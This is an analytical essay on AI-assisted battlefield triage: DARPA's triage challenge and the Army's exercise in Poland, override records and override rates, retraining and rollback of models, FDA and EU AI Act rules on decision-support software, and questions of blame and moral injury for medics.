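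Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal with a staged 13-vehicle crash and about two dozen casualties. Two medics watched pins appear on a map, red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead, and divided the casualties between themselves ("You go to 22, I'll go to 1"). One medic, James Martin, was preparing a tourniquet for a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from its upper thigh. In Tucker's account, information passes only from the machines to the medics, but a medic should be able to enter such a finding so that the software can reassess the casualty's priority.

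The rules let teams choose whether their systems would take in information from medics. Team members could not confirm or reject a proposed category, because DARPA wanted the triage algorithms to work without human help. Medics could ignore a pin and go elsewhere, but the score didn't measure whether they were right to do so, so the competition didn't test overrides.

It tested adaptation only to a limited extent. Smoke, darkness and noise degraded the sensors. Teams could resubmit evacuation priorities, and scorers compared the last submission with the casualty's condition in the final five minutes, so a system could score better by keeping up with changes. Teams learned the number of evacuation seats, between four and 12, before each run, so the rules did not include losing a vehicle.

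The limit on evacuation seats also had little effect on which choices scored well. Anyone who was unresponsive but alive had top priority for evacuation. If eight casualties met that definition and there were four seats, choosing any four of them earned full points, even if some would have died despite surgery. The competition tested whether machines could recognise the top group, but not whether they could allocate seats within it.

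DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said after the finals that the challenge had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The scoring can't support that, because it compared teams with one another and not with medics working alone. DARPA's list of winners also gives no scores for the finals. A single run is a poor basis for choosing a system. In the 2025 event, for which DARPA did publish scores, the runner-up in the finals, DART, came first in one run with 536 points and fourth in the other with 192.

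The separate data competition came closer to testing adjustment. DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* lists three tasks for algorithms in the finals: predicting later lifesaving treatments from the first five minutes of care, predicting treatments needed in the next 20 minutes as new data arrived, and scaling recommendations to the medical resources available. The last task is relevant to adjustment, but the competition used recorded patient data, so it couldn't show whether a medic would enter a change in time.

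DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes an earlier round that tested missing inputs by running algorithms on expanded health records, basic records and vital signs alone. One entry's score fell only from 16.93 with expanded records to 15.86 with vital signs alone. Another team, AUSTERE, scored 9.45 with expanded records, 15.17 with basic records and 9.59 with vital signs alone, so extra information doesn't always help.

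### The Army's exercise in Poland

In May 2026, the US Army tested commercial sensors with its own medics at the Bemowo Piskie Training Area in Poland. Hepburn reports in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine* that the prize challenge drew 198 submissions. Army and other defence experts read proposals, heard online pitches and chose six vendors, who shared in a $999,000 prize pool.

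The U.S. Army's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* describes an event where vendors trained soldiers to install and operate their devices. Medics then attached sensors to simulated casualties at the point of injury, and evaluators watched as the casualties moved through successive treatment points. The sensors came with predictive AI software linked to a device medics already carry. The planners wanted to know whether the systems gave useful information, whether they interfered with care and whether soldiers would trust them in the field.

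Such an exercise can reveal a sensor that falls off in the rain or an alarm that interrupts a medic at the wrong moment. It is less suited to measuring whether the software detects internal bleeding, which Hepburn lists among the evaluators' aims. A soldier playing a casualty isn't bleeding, so someone would have to feed the software artificial readings, as the ATRACT researchers did with their cadets. Neither account explains how the organisers handled this.

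Neither account mentions a medic changing a setting or overriding a recommendation. The Army used the performance data in deciding which products to adopt, but neither account gives any figures.

Tests on real patients would fill part of the gap. Lagazzi and colleagues plan to try Field AI Triage in ambulances, trauma bays and intensive care. Few of those patients will be competing for transport, so staged incidents will still be needed to test triage when transport is scarce.

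### What an override record should hold

Once medics use a system in earnest, their overrides become another source of evidence. For the man with the hole in his back, a useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Arm wound, steady pulse, blood pressure taken at 13:10, back not examined |
| Output | Delayed, fourth in the queue, leaves at 16:00 |
| Assumptions | Truck at 14:00 with two places, base rate 10%, software version, rule file |
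| Change | Immediate at 13:50, leaves at 14:00; the man with the thigh wound now waits |
| Reason | New finding: hole in lower back |
| Outcome | Surgeon's findings, complications and survival for both men |

An override record has to include the assumptions behind the recommendation, such as the number of trucks available. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the risk model was wrong or someone entered the wrong number of trucks. The record also has to include what happened to any patient who lost their place because of the override.

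The tablet can automatically save everything in an override record except the medic's reason and the casualty's outcome. The outcome may come from a hospital days later, so each casualty needs to keep the same number from the first card to the operating theatre. The tablet should also save accepted recommendations and note whether each one was on the screen before the medic decided. Otherwise, reviewers can't calculate an override rate or tell whether a medic agreed with a recommendation or made the same decision without reading it.

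### What a rising override rate can mean

As in the previous section, *p* is the share of outputs that are right, and *w* and *r* are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the medic overrides:

override rate = *pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*

| Situation | *p* | *w* | *r* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 90% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| After a distribution shift | 70% | 5% | 50% | 18.5% |
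| After a shift, with an exhausted medic who misses more errors | 70% | 5% | 25% | 11% |
| No shift, but the medic has come to distrust the software | 90% | 15% | 50% | 18.5% |

If the override rate doubles, the software may have become worse or the medic may trust it less. If she is exhausted, the rate may hardly change even when the software makes three times as many errors.

Small numbers make the signal even weaker. Suppose a unit investigates whenever medics override eight or more of 40 recommendations. In familiar conditions, chance alone would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time. After the shift, the rule would miss the problem slightly more than half the time. Pooling 200 recommendations from several units and investigating at 28 or more overrides would detect the shift about 95% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. However, pooling takes longer and works only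 if the units face the same change.

The reasons clinicians record for overrides help reviewers find the cause. A run of "transport changed" entries suggests that someone forgot to update the vehicle count. Many "bad reading" entries from one device suggest a broken sensor. If "new finding" appears mostly for small fragment wounds, the enemy may be using a weapon that the model's records don't cover. Reviewers should then check the outcomes of similar casualties whose recommendations nobody overrode, since some of them may have had the same hidden wounds.

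### Why overrides make poor training labels

Many overrides are mistakes, so treating each one as a correction is a poor way to train the next model. In the previous section's example of 1,000 casualties in familiar conditions, the medic overrides 95 of the software's outputs. The software was right in 45 of those cases, and in another ten the medic replaces one wrong category with another. Only the other 40 overrides give the right category, so a model trained to copy all 95 would mostly learn errors.

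Accepted outputs aren't reliable labels either, because 50 of the 905 she accepts are wrong. If developers treat her acceptance as proof that an output is correct, the next model will learn those 50 errors. Automation bias adds to these errors by making her more likely to accept wrong outputs.

Outcomes are better evidence, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the clinician rejected. For example, the man with the hole in his back left at 14:00. If he survives, the override may have saved him, but he might also have survived the wait.

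Comparing many casualties doesn't by itself solve this. Suppose the software classifies 100 casualties as delayed. The medic sends 20 of them early because something about them worries her, and three die (15%). Of the 80 who wait, four die (5%). A model trained on these records could estimate that leaving early triples the risk of death. But if six of the 20 would have died waiting, her overrides halved the deaths in that group. The model's estimate would be misleading because she chose the sickest people, partly on signs she never entered.

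Developers can more safely treat overrides as cases to investigate. A surgeon's finding of a torn artery is a more reliable label for a bleeding model than the medic's triage category, although casualties who die before surgery need a post-mortem examination to be counted fairly. To assess the priority decision, several clinicians could review each case using only the facts available at the time, without seeing what the software or the medic chose. When two casualties have nearly equal claims to a place, the software could choose at random and record that it did so. This would allow a fair comparison of their outcomes, but it would give no information about cases with unequal claims, which matter most.

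### Updates, retesting and rollback

Many problems in the override records won't require a new model. A missing box for "back examined" needs a change to the screen, and a wrong threshold needs a new rule file. When the model itself is at fault, a cautious update could go through these steps:

1. Clinicians and developers review the overrides, the missed errors and the outcomes, and agree on what went wrong.
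2. The developers build a new version and test it on incidents that they kept out of training. They hold back whole incidents, because casualties of the same explosion resemble one another.
3. They compare the old and new versions on stored cases and have clinicians examine every casualty whose category changes, including those in older conditions that may return.
4. Medics retest the new version in an exercise with the five changes described above.
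5. A few units run it silently beside the old version, then use it, before everyone else receives it.

Team Chiron's *Human-Machine Teaming for Stand-off Triage*, a presentation from another entrant in DARPA's challenge, describes a more automated process. It chooses the best model by cross-validation, which tests each model on portions of the data that it didn't train on, and deploys the winner automatically. This is fast, but a fault shared by all the data would pass unnoticed. If none of the records include a new kind of fragment wound, every candidate could fail on it. A clinician should therefore approve the release. (The next section covers regulators' approval of planned updates.)

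The Army directorate that helped run the Polish challenge already tests and revises other equipment in cycles. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that after soldiers tried supply and evacuation vehicles in Hawaii in November 2026, the makers had about 45 days to improve them before another assessment. Collecting enough outcomes to assess triage software may take longer than that, but 45 days may also be too long to leave a faulty rule misclassifying casualties. Units therefore need to be able to correct a setting quickly, without waiting for the slower process of replacing the model.

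Updates also need to be reversible. Before release, the developers should decide what would make them withdraw the new version, such as two bleeding casualties whom it cleared and the old version would have flagged. Each tablet should keep the previous model with its rule file and thresholds, because nobody has tested the old model with the new thresholds. Reverting must not erase the casualty records, overrides and vehicle counts that medics have entered since the update. It may also reorder the queue, so the medic should see who would move before she accepts the change.

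A unit without a network may miss both an update and the news that the update was faulty. DARPA's rules banned internet access during runs and required teams to move data off their base-station computers on discs or memory cards, after a scan for malware. A supply truck could carry updates to an aid station on the same kinds of discs or cards. The tablet should check each update's digital signature before installing it, because an enemy could leave a false update where a medic will find it. Installation should wait for a quiet period, since a medic treating casualties has no time to learn a changed screen.

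Some units will then have the new version and others the old one, so the same casualty may be classed as delayed at the collection point and immediate at the aid station. Putting the version number on the handover card would let the receiving team see why. If a fault is dangerous, headquarters can't wait for the truck to deliver an update. It could send a short radio message, which can get through when a large file can't, such as "Ignore level I for fragment wounds. Examine everyone."

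## Law and responsibility for the final decision

Headquarters can tell medics to ignore a faulty risk level, but rules set outside the unit determine what the software may do and who is responsible for its errors. In the United States, the FDA reviews most medical software of this kind before it goes on the market.

### What the Army's clearance covers

The FDA cleared APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's bleeding-risk app, on 5 April 2024. Lagasse (2024), in *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, calls it the first triage system the agency had cleared to assess the risk of hemorrhage in trauma patients. The Army used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared the app with a commercial product that monitors patients for unstable circulation. The FDA accepted the comparison even though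 the two products serve different patients in different settings and use different inputs, according to the clearance documents, which Innolitics republishes.

The APPRAISE-HRI app is cleared for medics to use in screening US service members after an injury, separating those who need immediate attention and evacuation from those who may not be at risk of bleeding. The Army does not intend it to diagnose or to direct treatment. According to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *APPRAISE-HRI, an artificial intelligence enabled decision-support application for military health care providers* (2024), the app is meant to provide "situational awareness" and inform care. The distinction between informing and directing care is less clear in a crowded aid station, where the choice of who leaves first also decides who reaches a surgeon in time.

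The stated use also leaves out wounded civilians and prisoners. US law generally lets clinicians use a cleared device on patients outside its stated use, and the Geneva rule on medical priority would make it hard to justify refusing a prisoner a useful test. But the medic would have to judge for herself whether the app works for that prisoner.

The app must also meet the special controls for its type of device. When the FDA created the category for the earlier product, it identified the risk that treatment could be delayed or incorrect because the output was wrong or because the user misread a correct output. The controls in the Federal Register (2022) address both problems. Makers must test the algorithm on independent data that represent the intended patients, and show that users understand the display. The labelling must state the key assumptions, warn of anything that can distort the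 output, and tell users to combine the output with other patient information.

In a usability study, Army medics found APPRAISE-HRI easy to use and interpreted its output correctly. The Army expects medics to receive training before they first use it. The Army has weaker evidence that the data represent the intended patients, because the validation patients differed from soldiers in age and injuries. It still concluded in its summary that the app met the data requirement.

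Under these terms, the medic makes every decision between the risk level and a place on the truck. The summary defines the risk levels by comparison with an average trauma population, so she has to allow for the base rate among her own casualties. The controls do not require a setting for the base rate or a way to record that she disagrees. They also do not cover the number of vehicles, the wait for a surgeon or the goal of triage.

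### When decision support counts as a medical device

Some decision-support software needs no FDA review at all. In 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells makers what the agency intends to enforce. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to escape regulation as a device:

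1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or laboratory instrument.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

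APPRAISE-HRI fails the first criterion because it analyses a stream of readings from a monitor. An app might pass if the medic types in one pulse and one blood pressure, since the FDA does not generally treat single routine readings as a pattern. The FDA does treat hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, so an app that passes when it sorts casualties once could fail if it also follows them over time, even though following them improves triage.

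Under the third criterion, software may offer a list of options, even in order of priority, but not a single directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other criteria.

Most triage software would still fail the fourth criterion. The FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. In one of its examples, which is close to battlefield evacuation, a program uses a radiologist's written findings and other facts recorded by a clinician to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The program doesn't analyse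 images or sensor signals, but the FDA regards it as a device because its output is specific and the decision is urgent. The FDA would tolerate software that recommends a single course of care for chronic back pain, but not the same software for acute back pain after an injury.

A maker therefore can't avoid review by adding a good explanation to a triage screen. An explanation is still useful, and the FDA's advice on it suits triage well. The agency recommends that software identify its inputs, describe in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm, and show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. It also recommends putting the facts that matter most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the user.

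The FDA's 2022 guidance ruled out time-critical software under the third criterion. In January 2026, the agency removed that limit but still considers urgency under the fourth criterion, as two FDA officials confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same, and points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A medic choosing passengers for a truck that is two hours away may have time to check the software's reasoning, but she won't once the truck is ready to leave, and the same software has to serve for both.

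The fourth criterion also refers to decisions about an individual patient. That fits a bleeding alert, but it is less clear how it applies to a tool such as ReSTART, which sets the order for groups of patients.

### Changes after clearance

Once the FDA has cleared a device, the maker has to decide whether each later change needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan settles some of these questions in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce each covered change without another application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

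The Army has no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for APPRAISE-HRI, according to the database entry *K233249 APPRAISE-HRI*. It would therefore have to assess a new base-rate setting under the ordinary rules and might have to apply again. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use PCCPs either, which the study describes as a missed opportunity.

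The plans cover changes by the maker, and the FDA's summary of its guidance does not address thresholds that a clinician edits. A maker could avoid the problem by submitting the range of settings as part of the original device. Suppose it tests an oxygen threshold at several values from 75% to 90%, and the FDA clears the software with that range. The medic at the mountain post who lowers the threshold from 85% to 75% is then using the device as cleared, as a nurse does when setting a monitor's alarm limits.

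A change control plan suits settings that do not exist yet. For a new weapon, the plan could require the developers to collect outcomes from a stated number of casualties and rerun the software on stored cases before adding a base rate. The plan would cover the new menu entry, but not a rule file written by a medic. It also would not easily cover a switch to prioritizing soldiers who can return to duty. The FDA cleared APPRAISE-HRI to find people at risk of bleeding, so a change of goal would probably be a new intended use and need a new submission.

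### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design for human oversight. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027.

Article 14 sets out the oversight. The maker has to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

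- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The Act also obliges hospitals to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A hospital that gave one nurse forty screens to watch would have trouble meeting that duty, even if the system were easy to override. The duty on automation bias is harder to enforce. A maker might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but even a training course did not eliminate the bias in the trial described earlier.

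Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets clinicians override a high-risk system but does not entitle them to adjust its thresholds or goals. A hospital that makes such adjustments can take on the maker's legal duties, because the Act gives those duties to anyone who substantially modifies the system. A change that the maker foresaw and assessed at the outset doesn't count as a substantial modification. European makers therefore have the same reason as American ones to define the permitted settings in advance.

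The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a triage system used only in an army's own aid station. Under its preamble, however, the Act does apply to a military system used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. If an army lends its triage tablets to a city hospital after a missile strike, the hospital would have to ensure that they comply. It could hardly do so that night, so armies that expect to share equipment would need to prepare the compliance documents beforehand.

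### Military policy in the United States and Britain

Armed forces have their own rules on human judgement over AI, mostly written for weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It governs weapon systems, so it does not determine who may override a triage category.

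The Pentagon's general ethical principles for AI, from 2020, hold personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using it. Personnel must also be able to trace how a system works, and to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that emphasised speed and directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. This wording prevents suppliers from restricting lawful military uses through their own terms. A developer who wanted a clinician to approve every triage decision would therefore have to build the approval step into the software instead of relying on its terms. It is unclear how much influence the 2020 principles still have alongside the new strategy.

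In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles that require clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turns these principles into procedures for defence projects. Both texts support giving medics an override, but they are too general to establish how much time or information a medic needs to have real control.

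### Who answers for a wrong decision

A civilian patient who suffers harm can usually sue for negligence, and a court would ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have with the same information. A wounded American soldier mostly can't sue, because in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. In 2019 Congress created a claims process for malpractice in military hospitals, but it doesn't cover aid stations in combat zones. After a death at the front, responsibility is more likely to mean an inquiry, disciplinary action or the medic's own remorse than a lawsuit.

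An inquiry could ask different questions depending on how the decision went wrong:

| What happened | Question about the medic | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted "delayed", and the man bled to death from a wound in his back | Did she have time to roll him over? | Developers whose tests missed such wounds, or whoever entered a wrong setting |
| She overrode a correct "immediate", and he died waiting | Was her reason sound, given what she knew then? | Trainers who never taught her what the risk level means |
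| She accepted ten outputs in a minute because casualties kept arriving | Could any medic have checked them at that pace? | Commanders who planned for that pace, and officials who approved the software for such use |

Judging a clinician by the outcome alone would be unfair, because a sensible decision can end badly. The override record helps reviewers judge the decision fairly because it shows what the clinician knew at the time.

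Blame can also distort later decisions. Suppose a medic thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong about a casualty, and expects one unit of blame for wrongly following its advice and two for wrongly refusing it. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she accepts the advice and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she refuses it. She protects herself by accepting advice that she believes is probably wrong, and would refuse it only if she were more than two-thirds sure of an error.

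Some evidence suggests that people do judge clinicians this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk. The cases involved a drug dose, not triage, and military investigators may reason differently. Still, the fear of legal trouble that some clinicians expressed in the emergency-care experiment seems reasonable.

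The Army would have a conflict of interest in any inquiry into APPRAISE-HRI. Its Surgeon General applied for the clearance, and the Army developed the app, employs the medic and would probably investigate the death. It therefore has an interest in finding that she misread the screen. Lagasse reports that two companies had said they wanted to license the app. A licensed version would bring in an outside maker, but that maker would have its own reasons to blame the user.

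### When the power to override is only nominal

Critics of human oversight object that an override button can move blame to the medic without giving her control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator of an automated system absorbs blame to protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A medic with 40 casualties would need more than 13 minutes to spend 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation, and if she has less time than that, her approval is only a formality.

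The FDA's own reasoning supports the objection. The agency regulates urgent decision support because it doubts that clinicians have time to review it. Yet in its special controls for APPRAISE-HRI, it tells the medic to treat the output as one piece of information among several, which assumes that she has time to review it.

One reply is that clinicians often do have real control, since some overrides in the three emergency departments described earlier improved triage. If a medic lost her override because she can't always use it, nobody could act on a wound that only she had found. This is a good reason to keep the override, but it does not justify blaming her when she had no time to use it.

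Another reply is that more than one person can be responsible. A commander can be responsible for sending one medic to do the work of four, and a developer for poor testing, even if the medic also made a mistake. That is right in principle, but in practice the last event in the record is the medic's tap, logged under her name. The decisions about staffing and testing are in other files, if they were recorded at all, and an inquiry would have to look for them deliberately.

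The override record could be used as evidence for or against a clinician. If it shows that she accepted a recommendation after two seconds, that is evidence that she didn't check it. But it may also show that nine other casualties arrived in the same five minutes. Investigators should have to consider both facts, so the system should save the number of casualties waiting along with her response.

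A more direct remedy is to call the arrangement delegation when clinicians can't review the recommendations. Suppose exercises show that medics can't review more than three recommendations a minute. Above that rate, the software could mark its outputs as unreviewed, and the commander who authorised its use at that rate would be responsible for relying on them. The medic would still be responsible for ignoring an obvious wound. This would match responsibility to control more closely, but software that sorts casualties without a clinician's review is directing their care, which APPRAISE-HRI's clearance does not cover.

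### Moral injury

After a triage decision, a medic may face moral injury as well as formal blame. Moral injury is lasting distress over something a person did, failed to do or could not prevent that violated their own values. A medic who gave the last place on a truck to one of two patients may think about the other for years. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives* (Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes moral injury from exhaustion and burnout, which rest and a lighter workload can relieve.

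They suggest that decision support may reduce the risk. A large war would force medics, many of them with little experience and no expert nearby, to make complex triage decisions repeatedly. They argue that specialist advice by telemedicine already lowers an inexperienced carer's stress and uncertainty, and that AI could provide similar help to far more people. A medic would plausibly find a terrible choice easier to live with if she had followed a tested method and could see later that no better option existed.

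Their article is a short review that calls for research, and it reports no trial in which software reduced moral injury. It draws on experience from the COVID-19 pandemic that links exhaustion and burnout to a desire to leave health care, but this is a different harm from moral injury by their own definition. Any benefit from a human adviser also may not carry over to software, because a specialist on the radio can share the decision with the medic and talk about it afterwards.

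Software could also make a medic's distress worse. If she overrides a recommendation and a patient dies, the record will show her that the software was right. She may feel that she abandoned her own judgement if she follows a recommendation against her instinct. If the system puts soldiers who can fight again ahead of the badly wounded, she might feel complicit in a rule she would never have chosen. Being able to refuse an output could protect her from that feeling, or it could leave her feeling more alone with the result.

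Researchers can't answer this question with exercises that use actors, because nobody dies in them. They would have to follow medics for months or years after real mass-casualty incidents and compare those who had decision support with those who did not. They would also need to know whether each medic could refuse the advice, whether she did, and how her commanders treated her afterwards.
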